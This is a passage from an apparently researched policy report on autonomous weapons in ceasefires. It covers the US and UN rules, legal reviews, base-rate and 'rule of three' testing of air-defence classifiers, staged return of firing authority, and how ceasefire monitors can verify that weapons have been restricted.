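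Software can also put a drone into a safe mode when it loses contact. *Guidelines & Key Issues*, which the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call wrote for Ukraine's forces, recommends that the drone then return to base, shut down or disable itself. It also advises crews to check before launch that this function is on. None of its rules deals with a ceasefire order.

An army at war has a strong reason to ignore the advice about lost links. It makes drones autonomous largely so that they can finish an attack after the enemy jams the radio, and a safe mode would let a jammer defeat every drone in range. In a truce, a safe mode does far less harm, because a drone that turns back unnecessarily only misses a patrol. The army can switch to it on the first day without retraining the drones or estimating the threat rate.

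Geneva Call also recommends using autonomous drones only where crews know how many civilians are present, can watch the area continuously and can step in if circumstances change. Once families start returning to a front-line village, the wartime estimate of civilian numbers is out of date, so the first condition would no longer be met.

### What the US directive requires

The most detailed public national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

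The 2023 version requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't, it must end the engagement or request more input. A semi-autonomous weapon, for which an operator picks the targets, must not start choosing its own targets if it loses contact. The equipment must also provide operators with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

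These limits apply to each engagement, so a battery can stay in automatic mode for a year and still comply every time it fires. They would stop a loitering drone from searching outside its assigned area, but they do not require anyone to shrink that area when a truce begins.

The directive requires a weapon to be checked again in two separate cases. One is any change to the system after its first operational tests, which requires new testing to make sure that safety features still work. Engineers rerun earlier software tests and look for new operating states, meaning new combinations of modes the weapon can enter. Changes that come from machine learning count too, so retraining a classifier on data about traffic during a truce would require new testing.

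The second trigger concerns approval by senior officials, which most autonomous weapons need before development and again before use. A variant of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered. This provision comes closest to addressing a ceasefire, because a weapon designed for a front line and reused at a checkpoint has a new operating environment even if its code is the same. But an air-defence battery that stays in place after the fighting stops is hardly a new variant, and the directive does not name a ceasefire as a change of environment.

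Many of the systems most likely to stay on during a truce don't need senior approval. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles and drones, although the testing rules still apply. The exemption makes sense in war because these weapons must react within seconds and are aimed at objects, not people. But they can kill the people aboard an aircraft if they mistake it for a missile.

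The Pentagon may soon change the rules. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered them to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. No updated text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". The memorandum defines "reliability" as performing as required "under given conditions", and "robustness" as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended ones. A wartime classifier can be reliable by that definition and still fail when a ceasefire changes the traffic. The memorandum calls for both qualities but leaves test methods to later documents.

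Analysts disagree about what the update should fix. CSIS argues that it will matter only if it widens the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that assigns targets to other weapons. In a truce, the command software would then fall under the same rules as the drones, so an outdated targeting program wouldn't be left running unexamined when the drones were grounded. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* argues, in effect, that definitions aren't enough and that human control has to be built into the code.

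Written rules help only if program managers follow them, and some don't. Eisner (2026) describes an October report in which a congressional watchdog found that weapons and other projects don't always adhere closely to the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. Human Rights Watch (2023) had asked the department to limit its use of waivers and pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones.

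### When to repeat a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to check whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The article has no provision on repeating the check.

In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises a new legal review when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed one, or when the state joins a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality. A state that buys a weapon already in service elsewhere should also do its own review, because the weapon is new to that state.

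Under this advice, replacing a classifier clearly calls for a review, because it changes how the weapon finds its targets. It is less clear whether raising the firing threshold for a truce does too. This modifies the weapon's behaviour but makes it fire less often, and a lawyer could reasonably treat it as a setting that the original review already covered. Lowering the threshold again when fighting resumes deserves more care, particularly if crews choose a number that nobody has reviewed.

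The harder case is a ceasefire in which the traffic around the weapon changes but nobody modifies the weapon itself, because a literal reading of Article 36 then requires no new review. The better argument for requiring one is that if the lawyers approved the weapon for use in a closed combat zone, they never approved it for use under an air corridor. An army could avoid the dispute by writing the assumed traffic and threat rate into the first review, with an instruction to reopen it when either changes.

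Article 36 doesn't bind every state. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, although its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Turkey isn't a party either. Its delegation said at UN talks in September 2026 that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, as a UN transcript shows. Geneva Call recommends that every autonomous drone undergo an Article 36 review, technical certification and a check of its emergency shutdown before combat use.

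### The November 2026 conference

In those UN talks, states had been trying to agree on rules for autonomous weapons as such. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) set up by the members of the CCW spent three years on a draft and adopted an amended version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The treaty's members then met at a review conference in Geneva in November to decide what to do with it.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal's wording changed on the final night. Earlier in the week, most states had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, the proposal used "elaborate" instead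 of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold favours a treaty and regards the result as a failure.

The conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to elaborate the instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law was enough. A campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but any of the treaty's 128 members can block consensus. The Swiss foreign ministry defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

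The 18 December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) includes several provisions relevant to a truce. Under these provisions, states should limit a weapon's autonomous operation by type of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter. They should also ensure that they can deactivate it in a timely manner, that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.

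Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the experts had agreed, in a report before the draft, that states should limit targets, duration and scope. The draft is vaguer than the rules for mines. It gives no number of days and no failure rate, and an army could read "timely" as an hour or a month. It also has no provision for the end of fighting, so a crew could renew a weapon's 24-hour limit every morning of a year-long truce and still comply.

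Under the draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Software that recalibrated itself by continually estimating the threat rate and moving its own firing threshold might break this rule, even if the change was in the safer direction. It could comply by suggesting the new threshold to a commander instead.

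The draft also calls for a new review of any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. This fills one gap in Article 36 but leaves the other, because a change in the traffic around the weapon would still not trigger a review. A separate prohibition could help, since it bars the use of a weapon whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as the law requires, in the circumstances of its use. An army that had measured the weapon's false alarms only in wartime would struggle to show that it could anticipate them in a truce.

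The experts changed parts of this text before adopting it, so the final provisions may differ. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

In a late clarification before the adoption, the chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, recorded that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on capability: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing". This affects armies that restrict a weapon instead of removing it, because an air-defence battery, for example, would still count as an autonomous weapon after its crew had switched it to manual. The chair also explained that a weapon falls within the definition if people choose a category of targets and the system decides which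 objects in that category to attack, as reportedly happened in Zaporizhzhia.

### Restrictions short of disposal

Armies have restricted weapons in several ways without destroying them. Most of the documented cases involve older equipment, and only some followed a ceasefire.

**Manual-only mode.** In 2003 the US Air Force ordered Patriot batteries to ask before firing, which in effect put them in manual mode. Buyers have also asked for this restriction in advance. The South Korean company DoDAAM told the BBC in 2015 that its Super aEgis II sentry gun originally had an automatic firing mode, but every customer wanted a safeguard that made a person approve each shot. Manual mode can be imposed quickly, but it can also be reversed quickly, so the restriction is easy to break unnoticed. It also depends on a crew that can judge what the system is tracking.

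Under a 2006 agreement that ended Nepal's civil war, Maoist fighters locked their weapons in containers under United Nations surveillance but kept the keys. The Nepalese army stored a similar number of weapons. An air-defence unit could similarly store its interceptors away from their launchers while keeping its radar on. A classifier's mistake could then waste people's time but could not cause a shootdown. However, reloading would take time, and an attacker could exploit the delay.

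**Geographic limits.** The Minsk agreement of February 2015 required Ukraine's army and the Russian-backed forces to withdraw heavy weapons to create a zone at least 50 kilometres wide, or 140 kilometres for the longest-range rockets. Monitors repeatedly found such weapons in areas where they were banned. In 1999, an agreement with NATO required Yugoslavia to withdraw its air defences from Kosovo and from the 25 kilometres beyond the province's boundary. Distance limits have an advantage over software settings because observers can see when a launcher is in the wrong place.

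No army is publicly known to have returned a weapon to an older version of its software because of a truce. It would be an odd choice, because the older version may lack security fixes and may not recognise drones that appeared during the war. Pre-war software can also contain wartime assumptions. The Patriot rules that misclassified the Tornado, for example, dated from before the invasion.

**Separate peacetime settings.** Armed forces already hold back some radar and radio settings in peacetime so that an enemy can't study them. US doctrine calls these settings "wartime reserve modes". Bodenmüller's proposal, described earlier, to use separate loss tables for different alert states is closer to what a ceasefire needs. Neither involves a second trained model, and there is no public record of an army fielding one classifier for war and another for a truce.

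Only the last two options would address a learned expectation of threat, and neither has a known user. The others prevent the weapon from acting on its errors. Restricting fire may be better in the first days of a truce because it works whatever the cause of the error and allows time to collect the labelled traffic data needed for retraining.

### Exported models and reused data

Withdrawing a trained model is harder to verify than destroying a stock of mines, where a state can show inspectors the empty store. A model is a file, so an army that withdraws it from one weapon may already have copied it to others or sold it abroad.

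An earlier version of the draft text nearly dealt with this. Under one paragraph, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. They could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September 2026. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia asked for a provision on transfers and on weapons that end up in the wrong hands.

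Even the deleted paragraph would not have covered most exports of war-trained models. A classifier that raises too many false alarms in peacetime may be lawful on the battlefield it was built for, so a ban on weapons that can never be used lawfully would not stop its sale for use at an airport.

The buyer's main difficulty is learning the base rate in the training data, which the odds correction requires. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. A seller could protect both and still disclose the share of hostile examples, when and where the data were collected, and the results of tests on civilian traffic. Without the share of hostile examples, the buyer would have to recalibrate using its own labelled traffic.

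Governments are making it easier to reuse models. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must make AI technologies available for multiple missions where possible, and set up joint exchanges of data and models within 120 days. Agencies could use such an exchange to move a classifier from a war zone to a border post without a sale or an export licence. They could also distribute a corrected version faster if the exchange's catalogue recorded what each model was trained on.

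The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a weapon mid-battle, but it also prevents a manufacturer from issuing a ceasefire update by itself. The army has to request or at least approve the update, so someone there has to know that the old settings are wrong.

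Ukraine uses a controlled platform to decide who can train models on its combat data, but little is known about what happens to those models afterwards. No public account describes a classifier trained on combat data moving from the battlefield into peacetime service.

### Withdraw autonomous functions or keep them?

The base-rate argument for switching off automatic fire when a truce begins is that attacks will then be so rare that most alarms will be false and automatic fire will prevent little harm. Switching it off on both sides would also remove the danger that one side's battery fires in error and causes the other's to do the same.

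The case for leaving automatic mode on is that truces are often broken. Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine in 2017, three years into a supposed truce. Most involved gunfire and artillery, so the count is little help in judging how often air defences were needed, but it shows that fighting can continue long after an agreement is signed. A rocket fired from a few kilometres away may leave no time for a person to decide, and an enemy that knows a battery has switched to manual has a reason to strike first.

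Much of the disagreement comes from treating all targets alike. The table applies the report's hypothetical classifier to aircraft and drones, with the unchanged operator from the earlier example. It also includes an invented rocket detector that catches the same share of attacks but mistakes only one harmless track in 100,000 for a rocket, since few harmless objects fly like one. In each case, one track in 4,000 is an attack.

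| Target and mode | Attacks stopped | Harmless objects fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and drones, automatic | 95% | 40 |
| Aircraft and drones, operator approves | 85% | 4.2 |
| Rockets, automatic | 95% | 0.04 |
| Rockets, operator too slow to approve | 0% | 0 |

Against aircraft and drones, automatic fire stops an additional one in ten attacks but fires on about 36 more harmless objects for every attacker, so it is worth keeping only if a missed attack is at least about 360 times as bad as a wrong shot. Against rockets, it is worth keeping unless a wrong shot is more than about 24 times as bad as a missed attack. A commander who considers a wrong shot ten times as bad as a missed attack, as in the earlier example, should therefore turn automatic fire off for aircraft and drones and leave it on for rockets.

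That compromise is weak because it relies on a guess about the rocket detector's false-alarm rate. The Patriot crews of 2003 mistook aircraft for missiles. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be four wrong shots for each rocket, and the same commander should turn off automatic fire for rockets too. An army that wants to keep automatic fire against rockets needs to measure the rate in its own traffic during a truce.

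Existing rules tend to make a similar exception for defence. The US directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior approval. Geneva Call would keep autonomous drones out of densely populated areas except in cases of imperative military necessity, and gives defence against attacks as its example. Neither exception was written to settle what should happen in a ceasefire, when "defence" covers both a battery expecting nightly raids and one that hasn't faced a real attack for months.

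Full withdrawal has worked when somebody else took over the defence. The Dayton agreement of 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia, required the former enemies to shut down their air-defence and fire-control radars within 72 hours and keep them off unless the commander of the NATO-led force agreed. NATO controlled the airspace, so none of them was exposed to the others' aircraft. Along a ceasefire line with no such guarantor, each side has to trust that the other has switched its weapons off, and neither is likely to go first without a way to check.

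## Testing and inspection before and during a ceasefire

An army that leaves an air-defence battery switched on during a truce has to show its own commanders that the battery will leave harmless traffic alone and still stop an attack. It also has to show the other side, and any monitors between the two, that it has restricted the battery as it promised. Testing can satisfy the commanders, but it requires a great deal of traffic. Outsiders can check a launcher's location much more easily than its software settings.

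### The rule of three

Suppose a battery has met n harmless objects and fired on none of them. If it wrongly fires on a share p of such objects, and the encounters are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that still fits the record reasonably well, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

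**p ≈ 3/n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, which means that if the true error rate were any higher, an error-free record this long would occur less than one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties over Iraq in 2003. If a battery tracked that many friendly aircraft without firing on any of them, the record would show only that its error rate was below about 1 in 13,700. At 4,000 tracks a week, as in the earlier example, collecting that record would take about ten weeks. A battery with an error rate of 1 in 13,700 would be unlikely to pass the test, and would fire on something harmless every three and a half weeks on average.

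Testing can expose a bad detector quickly, but confirming a very low error rate takes much longer. Supporting the error rate of 1 in 100,000 assumed earlier for a rocket detector takes 300,000 encounters without an error, or 75 weeks of traffic. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes only 3,000 such encounters, or less than a week.

The accuracy the detector needs depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose the commander considers a wrong shot ten times worse than a missed attack, and rockets arrive too fast for an operator to approve each shot. If one track in 4,000 is a rocket and the detector catches 95% of rockets, automatic fire is worthwhile if the error rate on harmless tracks is below 0.95 × (1/3,999) × (1/10), or about 1 in 42,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate requires about 126,000 harmless tracks without an error, which would take the battery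 more than seven months to encounter. If attacks became ten times rarer, the test would have to be ten times longer, and the weapon would have fewer rockets to intercept.

Armies can shorten the wait by pooling records from several batteries that run the same software, or by replaying old radar recordings through that software. Pooling averages results across sites, which may hide poor results from one badly placed battery, and old recordings lack the new traffic that a truce brings.

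The test count should include only aircraft that came within the weapon's range. If engineers change the software halfway through, they have to start counting again. Repeated attempts also weaken the result, because a system whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

### Why similar encounters count for less

The formula holds only if each encounter is an independent test, but in real traffic the same aircraft often fly the same routes. Suppose the 41,000 encounters came from 410 aircraft that each flew past 100 times on the same route. If the software always treats a given aircraft the same way, the army has run only 410 tests, and the limit rises from 1 in 13,700 to about 1 in 137.

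Real traffic lies between these extremes. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of encounters in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 41,000 encounters count as about 3,760 independent ones, which supports a limit of 1 in 1,250. Nobody knows the correlation for a military classifier, so an army would have to estimate it from its own near misses.

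A large number of clean encounters can also include very few with a particular kind of harmless traffic. Of 126,000 clean encounters, only 300 might involve monitors' quadcopters. The record would then support an error rate no better than 1 in 100 for quadcopters, and it would provide no evidence about a quadcopter model that has never flown past. The battery should keep a separate count for each kind of harmless traffic and restrict automatic fire where the count is low.

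Equipment failures need deliberate tests because they rarely occur in ordinary traffic. The Tornado's IFF was not working, and the Iranian unit's system was misaligned by 107 degrees. To test a battery for similar failures, an army must first disconnect the launchers. It can then fly one of its own aircraft past the battery with the aircraft's IFF switched off, or turn the radar's reference direction and see whether the crew notices.

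### Testing for misses with staged attacks

The tests described so far use only harmless traffic, so they cannot show whether the battery would miss an attack. A battery with its power cut off would pass all of them. The army therefore also has to stage attacks, for example by flying captured or copied drones towards the battery.

The same formula applies to misses, but the number of staged attacks needed is manageable because commanders can accept a much higher miss rate than false-alarm rate. If the battery detects all of 60 staged attacks, its miss rate is probably below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires it to detect all of 300. If the battery misses three of 60, it has caught 95% of them, but its true miss rate could still be about 12%.

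Sixty flights by one pilot in one model of drone are closer to one independent test than to 60. The pilots should vary their route, height and speed, and some should try to pass their drones off as aid flights. The army could reward pilots who get through, since an enemy preparing a surprise attack would have the same incentive to get through.

Staging a test attack near a ceasefire line is dangerous because the other side may mistake it for a real one. The army can instead use a range well behind the line, announce the test flights through the monitors, or feed recorded attacks into the software. Recordings test the classifier but not the radar that supplies its data. The crew also needs testing, because operators who rarely see a threat tend to become slower to report one. Preferably, the crew should not know which attacks are staged.

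### A proposed test sequence

No army is publicly known to follow a complete test procedure for weapons that will serve in a ceasefire. The sequence here is a proposal assembled from several sources. *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026), a policy brief for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls for field testing before deployment. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, suggests staged violations for monitoring software. The check for changed traffic comes from Lipton and colleagues, and the US directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests when software changes. Shadow operation and staged authority are general engineering practice, and the numbers come from the worked example.

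Engineers who recalibrate or retrain an air-defence battery's classifier should set aside some recordings from the truce for testing. They should split the data by date and by aircraft. If Monday's flight by an airliner is used for training and Tuesday's flight by the same airliner for testing, the classifier can pass by memorizing that aircraft. Engineers should leave part of the test data unused until the final test, because repeatedly adjusting a system to improve its test results in effect trains it on the test data. No truce recordings exist on the first day, so the battery has to start under restrictions.

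**Testers should check the calibration at the new base rate.** The corrected scores should add up to roughly the number of attacks that happen. A large error shows up almost at once. The hypothetical classifier raises about six alarms a day in the truce. If nobody has corrected its scores, the display shows each alarm as about 96% likely to be an attack, and by the evening nearly all of them have proved harmless. Smaller errors take much longer to find. In ten weeks there would be about 410 alarms and nine or ten real attacks, too few to tell whether an alarm means a 2.3% chance of an attack or a 1.5% chance.

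The system should be run in shadow, which means that the software works on live data but has no power to act. It records each shot it would have taken, and staff later compare the record with flight plans, landings and wreckage. Hospitals test medical software in a similar way in "silent trials", in which doctors don't see the output. The battery's crew shouldn't see the software's output either, so that their own decisions stay independent of it.

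The weak point of shadow operation is labelling the would-be shots as right or wrong. If the software would have fired at a small drone that flew away and was never identified, staff may be tempted to assume the drone was hostile. A stricter rule would count a would-be shot as wrong unless there is separate evidence of a threat. Shadow operation also can't show how a pilot would have responded to a radio warning, since the system never sent one.

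**Return authority by stages.** The table shows how much evidence each step might require.

| Stage | What the system may do | Clean encounters needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Record the shots it would have taken | None |
| Advice | Recommend a shot, which a person approves after checking flight lists | 12,000 (limit of 1 in 4,000) |
| Limited automatic fire | Fire by itself at rockets only | 126,000 (limit of 1 in 42,000) |

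If one track in 4,000 is an attack, the limit for the advice stage allows up to about half of the recommendations to be false. The system can collect the rest of its record during that stage, while a person decides whether to act on each recommendation. A false recommendation must count against the system even if the operator rejected it. The hypothetical classifier, which flags 1% of harmless traffic, would fail on its first day of shadow testing.

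**Decide in advance what ends the permission.** The system should drop back to an earlier stage when any of these things happens:

- It fires on something harmless, or recommends doing so.
- Engineers change its software, sensors or settings.
- A new kind of traffic appears, such as an aid corridor or a new model of monitors' drone.
- The battery loses its link to air traffic control or to the monitors.
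- A fixed period ends and nobody has renewed the permission.

A single mistake justifies the first trigger. One error in 126,000 encounters raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate from 1 in 42,000 to about 1 in 27,000, and automatic fire then no longer meets the standard.

The strongest objection to this sequence is that if no person can react to rockets in time, seven months of testing means seven months without a defence against them. A commander in a town under threat of rocket fire may reasonably reverse the burden of proof by leaving automatic mode on from the first day, relying on wartime recordings, and switching it off if it errs. This is easier to justify if the battery can fire only at tracks that come from the direction of known launch sites and fall too steeply to be aircraft, because few harmless objects would then be at risk.

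Forces already take some of these steps. The US retests systems after software changes, and the border laser went through a safety trial. The US Air Force's order restricting Patriot in 2003 resembles the last step, although nobody had decided in advance what would trigger it.

The clearest example of giving machines authority in stages is South Korea's three-phase plan for the demilitarised zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas, which Bosack describes in a brief. In the first phase, drones, ground robots and remotely controlled guns work alongside soldiers. In the second, fewer soldiers remain in the zone and operators control the machines from the rear. In the third, the machines run by themselves and people step in only when there is a problem. Bosack mentions no error rate that the machines must achieve before the next phase begins, and says that political pressure to show the systems in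 use has led to too little training and field testing. Bosack was deputy secretary of the commission that oversees the Korean armistice for the UN Command, so this judgement is informed, but the brief includes no test records to support it.

### What outsiders can inspect

A battery's commander and an inspector from the other side can both read its firing threshold on the same screen, but the crew can change the number as soon as the inspector leaves. The table compares the firing threshold with other restrictions. Its times are approximate and vary by weapon.

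| Restriction | How outsiders can check it | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold or manual mode | Only through the owner's screens and records | Seconds |
| Radar switched off | Radio receivers | Seconds to minutes |
| Interceptors stored away from launchers | Cameras, seals and sensors at the store | Perhaps an hour or more |
| Launchers withdrawn behind a line | Patrols, drones and satellites | Hours |

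A check can serve as a warning only if it works faster than the restriction can be undone. A sensor on the door of a weapon store will detect a crew reloading its launcher, which a satellite that passes every few hours may miss. *Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), another study for the Geneva centre, suggests surrounding withdrawn weapons with sensors that detect any movement in or out. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit*, by Dando, Egeland and Schutte, proposes using instruments that detect small vibrations in the ground and air to help monitor weapon stores. Neither method requires an army to reveal how its weapons work.

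These checks cover only the weapons that an army has declared. It may hide other missiles in a barn or put dummies in the store. Comparing the number of missiles with delivery records would help, but the army supplies those records too. Sensors can also be broken. Charap and colleagues suggest placing sea buoys close enough together for each to detect tampering with its neighbours. The same arrangement would work for sensors around a store.

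For software, the best available evidence is a record that its owner can't change without being detected. On the first day of the truce, the army computes a digital fingerprint of its settings file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single character. It gives the monitors only the code, so the file stays secret. After a disputed shootdown, the army hands over the file, and the monitors check that it produces the same code. A log of the battery's actions can be protected in a similar way. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so deleting or changing one breaks the chain. The monitors regularly receive the latest code so that they can tell if the army has rebuilt the whole log.

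This method proves which file the army promised to use, but not that the battery was running it, because the crew might have loaded another copy or disconnected the recorder. A sealed recorder on the cable between the computer and the launcher would be harder to evade, though the army would have to accept somebody else's device on its weapon. Sealed logs are therefore more useful for settling an argument after a shot than for preventing the shot.

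Monitors could also test how a battery behaves without looking inside it, by flying a known drone past and seeing whether the battery jams it or fires. By the rule of three, a year of daily flights without an incident would show only, with 95% confidence, that the battery attacks fewer than about 1 in 120 such flights. The result would show even less if the crew knew the timetable, because they could prepare for each flight.

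Both armies have good reason to want secrecy. An enemy that knows a battery's threshold can design an attack to stay just below it, and an inspector who visits a launcher learns where it is. Bosack argues that the parties can be open about which systems they use, for what purpose and under what limits, without giving away technical details. That reduces suspicion, but the other side still has to rely on a promise about software it can't see. An army that wants the other side to believe in its restraint would do better to store the interceptors, and to use software settings for its own safety.

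The case for letting the two armies inspect each other rests on research into past ceasefires between states. Charap and colleagues conclude from it that mutual inspections, site visits and aerial surveillance "may be associated with more durable peace". This may be partly because enemies who agree to inspections are already more willing to keep a truce. Russian and Ukrainian officers served on a joint commission from 2015 to 2017, and the RAND study proposes another to carry out inspections.

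### Writing drones and AI into the agreement

Inspectors need rules to check systems against, but ceasefire texts often don't mention those systems. The Korean armistice of 1953 has no provisions for uncrewed systems in the DMZ. In 2018 the two Koreas agreed to ban drones within 10 kilometres of the dividing line in the west and 15 kilometres in the east, but both have since abandoned that agreement. Bosack warns that one side may treat anything a ceasefire text does not expressly allow as a violation. The brief therefore recommends that the parties agree in advance which systems may operate, where, what they may do and who oversees them.

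Bosack also recommends keeping a person in the decision loop of any system that can use force in a DMZ, and letting only fixed surveillance equipment that cannot attack run by itself. Bosack further recommends that the parties buy equipment designed to monitor a peace, because battlefield systems serve a different purpose. North Korean soldiers sometimes work in the Korean DMZ with axes and other tools, which can look like small arms on a thermal camera, and people occasionally defect across the zone. A system tuned to find armed infiltrators could mistake these soldiers or defectors for infiltrators.

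This is the closest any of the recent ceasefire proposals comes to the problem of an inherited expectation of threat. Bosack supports it with examples from Korea rather than measurements, and does not say how often the recognition software already used on the zone's cameras makes such mistakes. The only weapon failure documented in the brief is a remotely controlled gun that did not fire when South Korean soldiers tried to use it in May 2020. Bosack also suggests no test for deciding when a system built for combat has been modified enough.

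The RAND study draws on broader evidence, including past ceasefires between states, interviews with officials and the failure of the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015. It concentrates on equipment for neutral monitors. Its main recommendations include a demilitarised zone, joint commissions, a large network of remote sensors and penalties for violations. None of them covers the settings of the weapons that the two armies would keep.

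The scale of a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire explains the interest in machines. Charap and colleagues put the line between the two armies, including the borders with Russia and Belarus, at about 3,300 kilometres. Matching the number of peacekeepers per kilometre in Cyprus in 1964 would take about 220,000 people, twice the number of UN peacekeepers worldwide today. Charap and colleagues acknowledge that such extrapolations could be far too high, but even a quarter of that number would be hard to find.

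An agreement needs to give drones particular attention because soldiers can't easily tell a monitor's drone from an enemy's. The RAND study recommends that monitors notify both armies of flights by their larger drones, so that any interference is clearly deliberate. This notice would also help a battery's crew identify the drone and give the battery's testers a reliable label for its track. However, violators would learn when to hide. Monitors could limit this problem by announcing a time window and an area instead of an exact route, or by sending small drones unannounced to places where no automatic weapon is active.

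Tethered balloons avoid part of the problem. They stay in one place, can carry radar and cameras for long periods, and are visibly not about to attack a trench. But they are easy to shoot at and have to come down in storms.

In November, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, launched *Integrating uncrewed aerial systems into ceasefire agreements* (2026), which deals with the risks that drones pose to truces and is meant to help negotiators and monitors. Its subject is the use of drones under an agreement, but the weapons that shoot at drones also need rules.

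An agreement on drones could include such rules with little extra effort. For example, it could require each side to keep counter-drone systems near the monitors' routes in manual mode, to log every drone it jams or shoots down, and to hand over the log within a day of a complaint. Neither side would have to disclose its classifier to comply.

### What remote monitoring achieved in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran the largest test so far of remote monitoring in a ceasefire. Its Special Monitoring Mission worked in Ukraine from 2014 until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. According to Charap and colleagues, the mission used more than 50 short- and medium-range drones, several long-range ones, 24 fixed cameras, acoustic sensors and satellite images. With this equipment, 600 monitors could cover 15,000 square kilometres.

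By April 2021 the cameras had recorded 279,000 ceasefire violations, about a fifth of all those the mission had observed. The cameras were especially valuable at night, when about half of the violations took place. Drones could also fly over minefields. After a landmine killed a medic in 2017, the mission kept its patrols on paved roads, so without drones it would have seen little of the land between them.

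The mission's acoustic sensors could locate a single shot but were of doubtful use when many weapons fired at once. Radars that trace shells back to the gun would have been better, but the mission did not deploy them because soldiers who detected the signal might have mistaken the radar for the enemy's and fired on it. The long-range drones required outside contractors, who cost 17% of the mission's budget in 2016.

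People also obstructed the mission, frequently jamming its drones. Nobody was held to account, since neither the mission's mandate nor the Minsk agreements had rules on interference with sensors. Grand-Clément (2022) mentions in *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* that monitors were at one point prevented from leaving their base. Kemp suggests that combatants targeted the cameras and drones to blind the international community.

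That is a plausible motive for some of the jamming, but a unit that has learned to treat every drone as a threat may also jam the monitors' drones without meaning to hide anything. The mission's experience isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Future monitors could do so by comparing how often a unit jams announced and unannounced flights. A unit that stops jamming once it knows whose drone is overhead probably had an identification problem, while one that jams the announced flights more probably has something to hide.

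Most of all, the mission lacked a way to act on what it saw. It had no mandate to say who was responsible for a violation. In *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, Verjee (2022) counts this among the mission's main weaknesses, along with disagreement over what the mandate meant. Hug, the mission's former first deputy chief, reviews its equipment in *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology*. Charap and colleagues conclude from Hug's work that no amount of technology can make up for a missing accountability mechanism.

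The mission's experience shows that remote sensors can find launchers in the wrong place and record shots over a wide area, even when an army does not want them to. But if a weapon has automatic modes, the sensors cannot show whether a person or a program decided to fire. Grand-Clément, who reviewed more than 60 ceasefire agreements and 18 kinds of monitoring technology, concludes that machines are better suited to observing events than to verifying whether somebody broke the rules. Settling a dispute over an automatic weapon would require both the sensor's record of the shot and the owner's log of the decision.

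### False reports from monitoring software

With hundreds of cameras and drones, a mission would collect far more video than its staff could watch, so Charap and colleagues recommend a central office where software flags unusual events for people to examine. That software has the same base-rate problem as the weapons, because most movement in a buffer zone is harmless.

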